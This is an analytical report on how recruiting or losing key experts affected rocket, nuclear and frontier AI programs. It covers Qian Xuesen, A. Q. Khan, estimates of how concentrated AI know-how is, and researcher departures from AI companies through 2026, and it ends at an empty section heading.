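While the Soviet Union was sending its German specialists home, the United States gave up one of its rocket scientists. Qian Xuesen had come from China as a student, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and questioned von Braun in Germany for the US military in 1945. In 1950 the American authorities accused him of having been a Communist, revoked his security clearance and detained him for about two weeks. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. After talks between the two governments, they let him leave for China in September 1955.

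China made Qian Xuesen head of its first missile research organization, the Fifth Academy, in October 1956. He helped write the country's long-term plan for rocketry and argued for giving missiles priority over aircraft. In 1960 China flew a copy of a Soviet missile, the R-2, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left. The first missile China designed itself crashed in 1962, and a revised version flew in 1964. Another version carried a live nuclear warhead in October 1966, and China launched its first satellite in April 1970.

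Qian had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied the R-2 and people to explain it, and from the engineers who led much of the detailed design. These included Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e and Liang Shoupan, who had all studied in the United States and returned before he did. Qian's main contribution was organization and judgment about what to attempt. China would probably have had to create something like the Fifth Academy by late 1957, when the Soviet Union agreed to supply missiles, so his arrival may have brought the start forward by only about a year. That estimate leaves out any later mistakes he prevented.

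Japan is a useful comparison because its engineers began launching small experimental rockets in 1955, the year Qian returned to China. Japan put a satellite in orbit in February 1970, ten weeks before China, with no comparable recruit and no Soviet missile to copy. But it had stronger industry, avoided the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution and launched a much lighter satellite. The comparison makes a delay of decades without Qian seem unlikely, but a delay of several years is possible.

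Losing the same man had no visible effect on the United States' missile dates. The laboratory he had helped found built the Explorer 1 satellite, and many other American engineers understood rockets. His departure therefore hurt the United States much less than his arrival helped China.

### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, brought Pakistan centrifuge designs and knowledge of the European companies that made the parts, as well as his own skill. In 1972 he went to work in the Netherlands for a company that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriched uranium for power stations. In September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. David Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* that Khan flew home in December 1975 as the Dutch authorities were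 growing suspicious. He soon ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory.

Pakistan had decided to build a bomb before it recruited A. Q. Khan. According to Quwa's *Pulse Check Season 1, Episode 7*, an American program had also trained about 500 Pakistani scientists and engineers in civilian nuclear work. In *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), Mansoor Ahmed argues that the country's atomic energy commission had chosen centrifuges before Khan's letter. Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, ten months before Khan came home. The commission also ran a network that bought equipment abroad. Its chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, expected export controls to tighten, so within two years he ordered enough equipment for the whole project. In this account, A. Q. Khan's information gave Pakistan confidence and a list of what to buy.

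Ahmed's account comes from one side of a bitter rivalry. Fair (2023), reviewing the book, notes that Munir Khan was Ahmed's uncle and that many of Ahmed's interviews came through that connection. But A. Q. Khan had an equally strong motive to portray the project as failing and himself as the only one who could rescue it. The dates of the laboratory and the purchasing network are better evidence than either man's reputation, and they show that A. Q. Khan joined an existing program.

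An American study from 1964 provides another way to estimate what he added. Union Carbide, a company that ran American enrichment plants, estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports these figures:

| Type of country | Without American know-how | With American know-how |
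|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Bhutto approved the laboratory, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). If Pakistan was an intermediate country, it took at least as long as Union Carbide thought such a country would need by itself, so Khan's help made no obvious difference. If Pakistan had too little industry to be an intermediate country, it could not have succeeded without foreign help, much of which Khan provided. The ten-year timeline is therefore consistent with Khan and his suppliers having saved almost no time or having made the project possible.

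Other countries' experience suggests that foreign help saved Pakistan a modest amount of time. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied 21 centrifuge programs and found that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states can build basic centrifuges without foreign help. However, Kemp dates the start of this wider access to the 1970s and 1980s, which may have been too late to help Pakistan at the start of its program. Stolen designs and foreign suppliers probably saved it some years of trial and error.

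Khan later sold what he had brought home. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in the mid-1980s he ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and that he sold nuclear technology to Iran and offered some to Iraq. North Korea and Libya also became customers. These countries received designs, parts and advice but did not have Khan to run their programs:

- Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, about two years after Khan came home.
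- Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 and did not enrich uranium in a working group of centrifuges until 2006.
- North Korea, which bought centrifuges in the 1990s, showed visiting Americans a large plant in 2010.
- Libya bought equipment from the late 1990s but still had no working plant when it gave up its program in December 2003.

Having Khan in charge may explain part of Pakistan's lead. But Pakistan also had trained staff, steady funding and a government that wanted quick results, while Iran paused its work for political reasons. Kemp blames Libya's failure on its political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. Libya's experience shows that designs and imported machines are of little use without people who can organize the work.

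### Why a gain does not predict an equal loss

An expert usually adds most to a program that lacks the expert's skill. Qian was one of many rocket specialists in the United States but one of a few in China. The program also needs people who can learn from the expert. Union Carbide estimated that American know-how saved a highly industrial country three years and an intermediate one only two, although the intermediate country presumably knew less.

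Experts also pass on what they know. A program that would save three years by recruiting an expert loses nearly all of that saving if he leaves in the first week, but perhaps none of it if he leaves once several colleagues can do the work. Riehl moved to another laboratory in 1950, when production at Elektrostal was running smoothly. Pakistan removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001 and put him under house arrest in 2004, and its arsenal has since grown several times larger.

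With the centrifuge, however, an outsider made a large difference to a country that already had an experienced team. During the war, the American physicist Jesse Beams led the Manhattan Project's work on centrifuges at the University of Virginia. He could not make them run reliably, and the project dropped them in 1944. In the Soviet Union, a group under the German physicist Max Steenbeck, with the Austrian Gernot Zippe in charge of experiments, solved the problem with a lighter and simpler machine. Zippe had been a prisoner of war, and after his release he went to Beams's university in 1958 to reproduce the design.

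*Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes Kemp's finding that the main changes were to the bearings, vibration damping and motor, and relied mostly on engineering ideas from around 1900. Beams could have used the same ideas. Wellerstein points out that the Manhattan Project usually gave each method to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist, so if that scientist went in the wrong direction, nobody else was working on an alternative. As with the outsiders who entered medical subfields after a star's death, a newcomer may be most useful to an experienced group that is stuck.

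A trained team still needs an expert if no one else on it has his skill. But Zippe's help did not get the United States a bomb any sooner, because the country already made weapons uranium by another method. The work also continued after he returned to Europe in 1960. Drawing on his design, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people learned within 15 months to make all the components and run a linked group of centrifuges.

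A typical recruit probably adds less than these cases suggest, because historians write more about recruits who mattered. The CIA considered the German group at Sungul, in the Urals, the least important of those in the Soviet atomic project. The group did some work on radiation and biology, and Oleynikov found that none of its results won a state prize. A program can lose as much from a recruit's departure as it gained by hiring him only if nobody else has learned to do his work, as with Egypt's German rocket engineers.

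## How concentrated frontier AI know-how is

Losing a specialist set back a rocket or nuclear program most when nobody else on the team had the same skill. *Frontier AI* is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. How vulnerable it is to such losses depends on how many people have the scarcest skills and how quickly others could learn them. Companies don't publish this, so outsiders infer it from insiders' remarks, author lists, headcounts, pay and how quickly rivals catch up.

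### What a frontier model requires

A frontier model is a neural network, a program that developers train by adjusting billions of numerical settings called *weights*. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other material. In post-training, developers make it more useful with smaller sets of examples, human ratings and automated trial and error. Both stages require data, computing power (*compute*) and engineers who can keep many thousands of chips working together.

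They also take *algorithmic insights*, methods that get more capability from the same compute. A famous example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND, report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are *L* months behind the leader's needs this much compute to match it:

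leader's compute × 2^(*L* ÷ 8)

A company whose methods are three months behind the leader's needs about 30 percent more compute to match it, and a company one year behind needs 2.8 times as much. By the same formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods about 27 months ahead to match it. These figures are rough because the rate at which methods improve is an average and some insights help large training runs more than small ones.

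When a researcher leaves, the company keeps its chips, data and finished weights, along with the code and documents that record many of the insights. It mainly loses the researcher's judgment about things like which promising changes to include in the next big training run, or whether a strange result comes from a faulty method or a software bug.

Know-how can be concentrated in individuals, teams, companies or countries. A company, like a weapons program, is most vulnerable to losing people when only one person or one close team has a skill. But if many people at just three companies understand a method, none of the three would suffer much from losing one such person, while a fourth company could gain a great deal by hiring them.

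### The remark about 100 people

Writers on AI talent often repeat that only about 100 people in the world know how to build a leading model. One published source is Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. It cites an unnamed "accomplished AI technologist" who once put the number at "maybe 100 people." The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* attributes an estimate of "only a couple hundred" to the entrepreneur Naveen Rao.

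The figure is therefore an undated guess that reached print secondhand. The investor added that the number had since grown as AI research and open-source models became more popular, a qualification easily lost when people repeat the remark. The commentary also argues that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers, which a small number would support.

Neither remark explains what counts as knowing how to build a model. Many engineers could reproduce an older model from published papers. Fewer could fix a large training run that was going wrong, and fewer still have chosen the design of a model that later led the field.

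### Author lists, headcounts and pay

AI companies' own papers provide firmer numbers, but those numbers vary widely. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The initials of the first 43 spell a sentence about the model, so at least those names are not in order of contribution.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025. They found that the R1 paper named 18 of its 194 contributors as "core." The paper on V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, listed 197 people, about 150 of them in research and engineering. Most of the others labeled data or worked on business and legal compliance.

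Zegart and Johnston counted 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers, of whom 31 worked on all five. In their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which added two papers, they counted 356 contributors, of whom 31 worked on all seven. These should be the same 31 people, unless the update's stricter rules for inclusion changed the group. DeepSeek seems to have kept a stable core for more than two years while the number of other contributors grew by well over half.

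If five or six companies each had a core the size of R1's, the total would be around 100, so the remark may have been a fair estimate of the number of lead researchers at the time. That would not mean each of them was irreplaceable. Companies decide whom to call core contributors, and knowing who led the work does not establish whether others could have done it.

Citations are no better a guide. OpenAI's report on its o1 model has 265 authors, who had an average of 4,403 citations each but a median of only 338, so a few highly cited scientists account for most of the total. The median for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 in early 2025 to 681 a year later, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers. Citations also miss engineers who are essential to training a model but seldom publish.

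OpenAI and Anthropic each employ many more people than any of these groups contains. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

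Most employees at Anthropic and OpenAI do not develop models. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 7 percent of OpenAI's. If the same shares applied to existing staff, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. The real numbers are probably higher, because both companies had recently shifted their hiring toward sales.

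| Measure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the Brookings commentary | about 100 | One insider's guess |
| Core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 | 18 | People DeepSeek singled out from 194 |
| Contributors to all seven DeepSeek papers | 31 | A steady core among 356 people |
| Authors of OpenAI's o1 report | 265 | Everyone credited on one document |
| Authors of Google's Gemini 2.5 report | 3,295 | Everyone credited across a family of models |
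| Anthropic's staff, September 2026 | about 5,300 | All employees, including sales and support |

Fast growth also means that few employees have much experience with their company's earlier models. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI's staff was growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. When a company triples in a year, at least two thirds of its employees have been there for less than 12 months. But the newcomers are potential successors if experienced staff have time to teach them.

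Pay suggests that skilled researchers are scarce, although it overstates how hard they are to replace. The Brookings commentary reported pay packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers in early 2025. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's average cost per employee at more than $100,000 a month, a figure that includes staff whose work has little to do with model research.

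Companies pay researchers so much partly because small improvements are worth a lot of money to them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds a method that cuts the bill by 1 percent, or $100 million a year. If a colleague would have found the same method six months later, the researcher saved the company $50 million, but leaving afterward caused no delay.

### Companies and countries

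Nobody can practice training a frontier model without access to an enormous number of chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that Anthropic probably had over a million. People who want this experience therefore have few employers to choose from. Axios reports in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that the leading companies hire from the same small pool and that researchers often move between them. Heath (2026) reported in *The AI frontier is closing* that researchers at a San Francisco gathering in mid-2026 worried that too much talent, compute and data was collecting inside a few closed companies.

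These researchers also share an intellectual background. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the field's main technical lineages to a small number of institutions and people, and calls the network insular. That could make its members easier to replace, since many of them learned the same methods. It could also lead them to overlook the same alternative, as the Manhattan Project's centrifuge group overlooked a simpler design.

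Many more people could learn to train frontier models than have done it. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) searched among 3 million consultants and estimated that the number of people with real research skill at companies offering machine-learning services is in the low thousands. The paper suggests having them check the safety of AI systems. Probably few of them have worked on a frontier training run, but they already have some of the skills needed.

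The United States attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which relies partly on 2023 data. DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a company that succeeded outside the United States. In the Hoover update, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek researchers with known affiliations (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had at least ten of the core group of 31. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

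Some of these career histories may be wrong. The first study took them from OpenAlex, an automated catalog of publications, which placed DeepSeek authors at an American children's hospital and a health care company, probably because it confused people who share a name. Such errors would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so correcting them would strengthen the finding that China can train most of the people it needs.

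DeepSeek's record shows that more than one country has the know-how to build near-frontier models. But the United States still has an advantage in recruiting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### How algorithmic insights spread

RAND's study drew on a literature review, interviews and a 2025 workshop with 20 experts, mostly in security, to work out how a company could protect its insights. Weights are files that a company can lock on a few servers, but insights are spread across code on developers' machines, design documents, slides, messages and the memories of researchers, executives and other staff. A company can restrict access to each of these, but it can't close them all off and still get work done.

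Insights also vary in size. Some, such as a trick for tuning a model, take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the transformer changed the field, yet someone could have given it away in a phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts were most concerned about human sources, including employees who reveal things unintentionally.

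According to the study, which did not measure how fast insights leak, an insight's advantage can last from weeks to years, depending on how soon a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it. Rediscovery is easier to observe than leaks. For example, Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

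Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread at a similar speed. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI estimates took perhaps a tenth as much compute to train. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea before o1 appeared, but either way it did not need to hire the team that built o1. Competitors also learned from o1's release that the approach worked, so they did not have to spend time finding out, much as later nuclear programs learned from the first atomic bomb that such a weapon was possible.

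*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, are another sign of how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant lag, although their developers usually have much less compute. Part of that lag reflects training time rather than a gap in know-how. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on release day would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI assumes would take about three months.

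A developer can catch up with a leader without learning how the leader built its model. One way is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model, the smaller model answered 94 percent of a set of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 97 percent for R1. On difficult science questions, it scored 62 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Open-weight models that rely on distillation therefore make know-how look more widespread than it is.

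### What competitors still have to learn for themselves

DeepSeek's open-weight models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks, so the barrier facing open-source developers was lower than it had looked. Earlier, when GPT-4, released in 2023, was still the leading model, a guest on the ChinaTalk podcast argued that these developers would struggle to surpass it because so much went into such a model that a team could only work it out through long experimentation. DeepSeek did experiment a great deal, and RAND cites estimates that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

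How companies use compute suggests that experiments remain necessary. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If published papers and leaks had given them everything they needed, they could have skipped most of those experiments. Some may have tested the companies' own new ideas, but others were probably needed to find out which published methods work together at scale. Papers seldom list the methods that failed, and RAND's experts counted knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an algorithmic insight.

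Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter article by a researcher who trains open models, suggests that finding a method is much harder than repeating it. More than 20 people worked for about four months in 2024 on Tülu 3, a project that improved existing models through post-training, and they evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model. The article estimates that two to four engineers could apply the same approach now, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These are one person's estimates, and they concern the cheaper stage of training.

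Pretraining is harder to learn by repetition because even a large company does only a few major runs a year. The Interconnects article, which also draws on private conversations with leaders of frontier companies, says that core modeling teams stay small as companies grow. A company can add any number of people to collect data or write tests, but it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final choices about a model's design and data. If five people make those choices for two runs a year, only those five get that experience, however many thousands the company employs. Nuclear weapons designers were scarce for a similar reason.

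These skills are scarce at any one time, but they lose value quickly. A weapons designer's apprenticeship took five to ten years, and what the designer learned remained useful for decades. The first reasoning model was four months old when DeepSeek copied the idea, so nobody had years of experience with such models. An AI company that loses its experts in a current method may have to wait months for others to relearn it, but a better method may make that skill less important in the meantime.

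The evidence that frontier AI know-how is concentrated is strongest for teams. Several companies in two countries can build models at or near the frontier, so it is unlikely that any one person holds an essential secret for long. But within each company, a few dozen people seem to make the decisions that a large training run depends on, and they probably have the kind of team-specific capital that inventors lost when a close colleague died.

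Measures against leaks could make these teams smaller still. RAND recommends dividing sensitive insights into compartments, and at its highest security level nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The Interconnects article advises companies against compartments because researchers need to build quickly on one another's results. Compartments would also increase *key-person dependence*, the degree to which a project would stall if one or a few particular people left. Secrecy reportedly had this effect in Iran's weapons program.

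## What happened when researchers left AI companies

News outlets report many departures from AI companies, and the companies release new models every few months, so outsiders can check whether a company fell behind after losing part of a core team. These cases are weaker evidence than the studies of sudden deaths in civilian science, because people choose when to leave. They often go when the work is going badly, so a company that falls behind after a departure may have been falling behind already.

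Test scores from different months are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into an index, changed many of the tests in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 before the change and 50 after. A company's rank on a given date is therefore a safer guide than its score.

### The group that founded Anthropic

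Around the end of 2020, about a dozen people, including the vice president of research, left OpenAI, which then had fewer than 200 employees. They founded Anthropic the following year. About a quarter of the 31 people who wrote the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, soon worked at Anthropic.

OpenAI kept releasing models. Within 18 months it had released Codex, which writes software, and InstructGPT, which was trained on human ratings to follow instructions. Its next flagship model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, almost 34 months after GPT-3. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been 15 months.

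If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to its earlier pace, the departures delayed it by at most 19 months. The actual delay was probably far shorter. OpenAI spent much of that time rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft, and it spent another six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. In the meantime, no rival offered the public a better language model.

Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4 and roughly matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 a year later, about three years after its founding. It had trained an early Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, so the release dates overstate how long it needed. On November 17, 2026, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Without the 2020 departures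 from OpenAI, the company would not have had this competitor, but the departures do not explain the ranking because both companies had hired thousands of people by then.

### The threatened walkout of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board relented, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. The Brookings commentary cites this episode as an example of the researchers' power.

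The staff held that power as a group, since the board could probably have replaced any one of the 700 but not all of them. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the large supply of chips and the license to OpenAI's models that the staff would have needed to carry on. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

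The episode cannot show how long a walkout would have delayed OpenAI, because almost nobody left. The company released GPT-4o six months later and previewed o1, its first reasoning model, ten months later. Several senior people did leave in 2024, including the chief scientist, who started Safe Superintelligence, and the chief technology officer, who started Thinking Machines Lab.

### Meta's hiring drive of 2025

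After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta set out to hire people with the expertise it lacked. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a training-data supplier, chiefly to hire its chief executive and some of his staff (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, 2026). It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

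Fortune (2025) reported that Meta hired four researchers from OpenAI in late June 2025, including one who had led a team there. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six weeks later, too soon for the loss to have had much effect. Meta's release of Muse Spark, the first model from its new group, in April 2026 was a better test. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model scored 52 on the index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. So OpenAI was still ahead of Meta almost ten months after losing the four researchers.

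Meta's gain was large. The better of the two Llama 4 models had scored 18 on its release. Part of the gain came from reasoning, a technique the industry had adopted but Llama 4 did not use. But Meta also kept improving relative to its rivals, and by early September 2026 a newer Meta model ranked behind only two Claude models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

The new staff were only one cause of Meta's recovery. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a 14-month overhaul in which the company rebuilt its training system from scratch, and says that Meta trained its latest model at a gigawatt-scale data center. More computing power is unlikely to explain the whole recovery, though, since Meta already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when Llama 4 disappointed. It needed people who knew how to use them, and its new recruits had done similar work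 elsewhere.

Some of those recruits left almost immediately. By late August 2025, one member of the small core team had left after a few weeks. According to The Decoder (2025), Meta said two others who left had belonged to the wider organization. Gizmodo cited a count of at least eight departures from the superintelligence group, including engineers and a product leader as well as researchers. Some of the eight had worked at Meta for years. Meta still released a competitive model eight months later, although it might have done so sooner if these people had stayed.

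### Thinking Machines and other small companies

A start-up has fewer people who can cover for a colleague. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Meta tried to hire its staff. Everyone refused at first, according to Contrary Research, but one co-founder later accepted. Two more co-founders and a founding researcher returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A fourth co-founder left in the summer of 2026, reportedly also for OpenAI, which meant the company had lost four of its six co-founders in less than a year.

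Thinking Machines had released one product by January 2026, a tool for adapting other developers' models. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) list several reasons for staff to leave. The start-up could not match the cash that larger companies offered, and its shares were riskier. It may also have struggled to get enough chips, and some staff had been frustrated by unclear product plans. A former OpenAI researcher suggested that OpenAI also saw a chance to hurt the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

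Thinking Machines survived and released models of its own. In November 2026 its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, but a small model is not meant to compete with the largest ones. The company had no general-purpose model before the departures, so its pace before and after them can't be compared. The effect is also hard to measure at Safe Superintelligence. It lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025 and had released no model by January 2026, but Ilya Sutskever, another of its founders, had said it might release nothing until it made a fundamental breakthrough.

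Departures had a clearer effect in two earlier cases, where they ended small companies' efforts to build leading models. No departure has done that to OpenAI or Google. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection, which had been training its own large models for a consumer chatbot, turned to selling AI services to businesses. That August, Google hired both founders of Character.AI and part of its research team. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but switched to other companies' models. In both cases the larger company also paid to license the start-up's technology, so the owners had agreed to the change of direction.

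Company size explains much of the difference. If two of six founders share a skill and four of the six leave at random, the chance that both people with that skill leave is 4/6 × 3/5, or 40 percent. If two of 100 senior researchers share a skill and six of the 100 leave at random, the chance is 6/100 × 5/99, or about 0.3 percent.

### Google in 2026

Google lost six senior researchers between June and August 2026. Two of them left within two days of each other in June. A leader of its Gemini models, whom Google had rehired through its $2.7 billion Character.AI deal, went to OpenAI, and a Nobel laureate went to Anthropic.

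On August 5 four more senior researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. They included both of Gemini's remaining technical leads, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). On the same day the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave up day-to-day management. His replacement had worked there for 13 years. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 4 percent, which reduced its market value by about $175 billion, according to *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

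Eight weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with OpenAI's best model and put Google back among the top three developers (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Its successor took first place on October 28 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Within three weeks new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed Google back to third.

Investors seem to have overestimated the immediate damage, but these releases provide little evidence about the long-term effect. Google staff had been using Argon for weeks before the launch, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). If training took the three months that Epoch AI assumes, Google probably made the main design decisions before the leaders left. If a new generation takes a year from the first design choices to release, the first one that Google plans entirely without them will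 not appear until the second half of 2027.

Google was also in trouble before most of these people left. It had led the field in autumn 2025 and then fallen behind. In May 2026 its chief executive promised a major new model for June, but Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model observers expected, never came out. Argon appeared three to four months after the promised date. The August departures cannot have caused a delay that began in June, and the June departures came too late to explain most of it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) cites company sources who partly blamed low morale, which may have caused both the delay and the departures.

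### A change of leaders at Qwen

In March 2026, the Chinese technology company Alibaba lost the technical lead of its Qwen AI models, who resigned, and at least one other senior member of the team left at about the same time. Press reports linked the departures to a reorganization. Alibaba had released Qwen 3.5 a few weeks earlier.

The team continued to release models. In mid-November, eight months later, Qwen 3.8 Max ranked 25th on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news site, lists Qwen at 1,484 points and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,526. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 42-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. Three leading models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu were within three points of Qwen, so it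 had not fallen noticeably behind its closest domestic competitors. But the ranking measures what users like, and a team could lose research ability for some time before users noticed.

### Large and small companies compared

| Company and date | Loss | What followed | Other causes at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | About a dozen people, who founded Anthropic | Codex and InstructGPT within 18 months, GPT-4 after about 27 | New supercomputer and training software, safety work |
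| OpenAI, November 2023 | Its chief executive, for five days | GPT-4o after 6 months, o1 after 10 | Staff did not carry out their threat |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | At least four researchers, to Meta | GPT-5 after six weeks, still ahead of Meta in April 2026 | It was also hiring from rivals |
| Meta, summer 2025 | At least eight people from its new group | Competitive model after about 8 months | Heavy hiring and spending on data centers |
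| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Four of six co-founders and several researchers | A small model that scored 20 in November 2026 | Pay, access to chips, unclear plans |
| Google, June–August 2026 | Six senior researchers | First place 12 weeks after the August departures, third after 15 | New models almost finished, earlier delays |
| Alibaba's Qwen team, March 2026 | Technical lead and at least one colleague | Level with Chinese rivals after 8 months | Reorganization |

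No established company in these cases stopped releasing competitive models, but the periods after the departures are short. Only the first three cases have a full or nearly full 18 months of later releases, and Google's record covers less than four months after its August losses.

The table also leaves out the people these companies hired. OpenAI lost researchers to Meta in 2025, then hired two of Thinking Machines' co-founders in January 2026 and a leader of Gemini in June. A company that replaces the experienced people it loses is in a different position from one that only loses people. If all the companies lost people at similar rates, they could also all slow down without their rankings changing. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain, effects that a comparison would miss if every company experienced them.

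Companies that hired experienced teams gained quickly, as China did when Qian Xuesen returned from the United States. Meta went from a widely criticized model to a top-five one in a year. Anthropic took about three years to match OpenAI, but it started without Meta's money, chips or existing staff. FutureSearch, which publishes AI-generated forecasts, expects non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months to limit how fast new laboratories can hire senior people, but California, where most of the American companies are based, does not enforce non-competes for ordinary employees.

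### Departures and sudden losses

A researcher who moves to a rival can shrink a company's lead more than one who dies. Suppose a company is three months ahead, and losing a researcher slows it by one month. If the researcher dies, the lead shrinks to two months. If the researcher joins the rival and speeds the rival up by a month, the lead shrinks to one month. Rankings after a departure therefore exaggerate how much the company itself has slowed down.

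The same move may not delay the field as a whole, because the researcher is still working. Former colleagues may also be able to work with someone who has left on good terms. Google invested in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its computing power for the first year, and the two companies plan to continue doing research together.

Departures also give a company time to adjust, though sometimes very little. The four co-founders left Thinking Machines over most of a year, so their colleagues had months to take over some of their work. But in January 2026, by OpenAI's account, Thinking Machines' chief technology officer told the chief executive on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and she dismissed him that Wednesday. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him and two of his colleagues, after several weeks of talks.

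## How vulnerable frontier AI is to the loss of researchers

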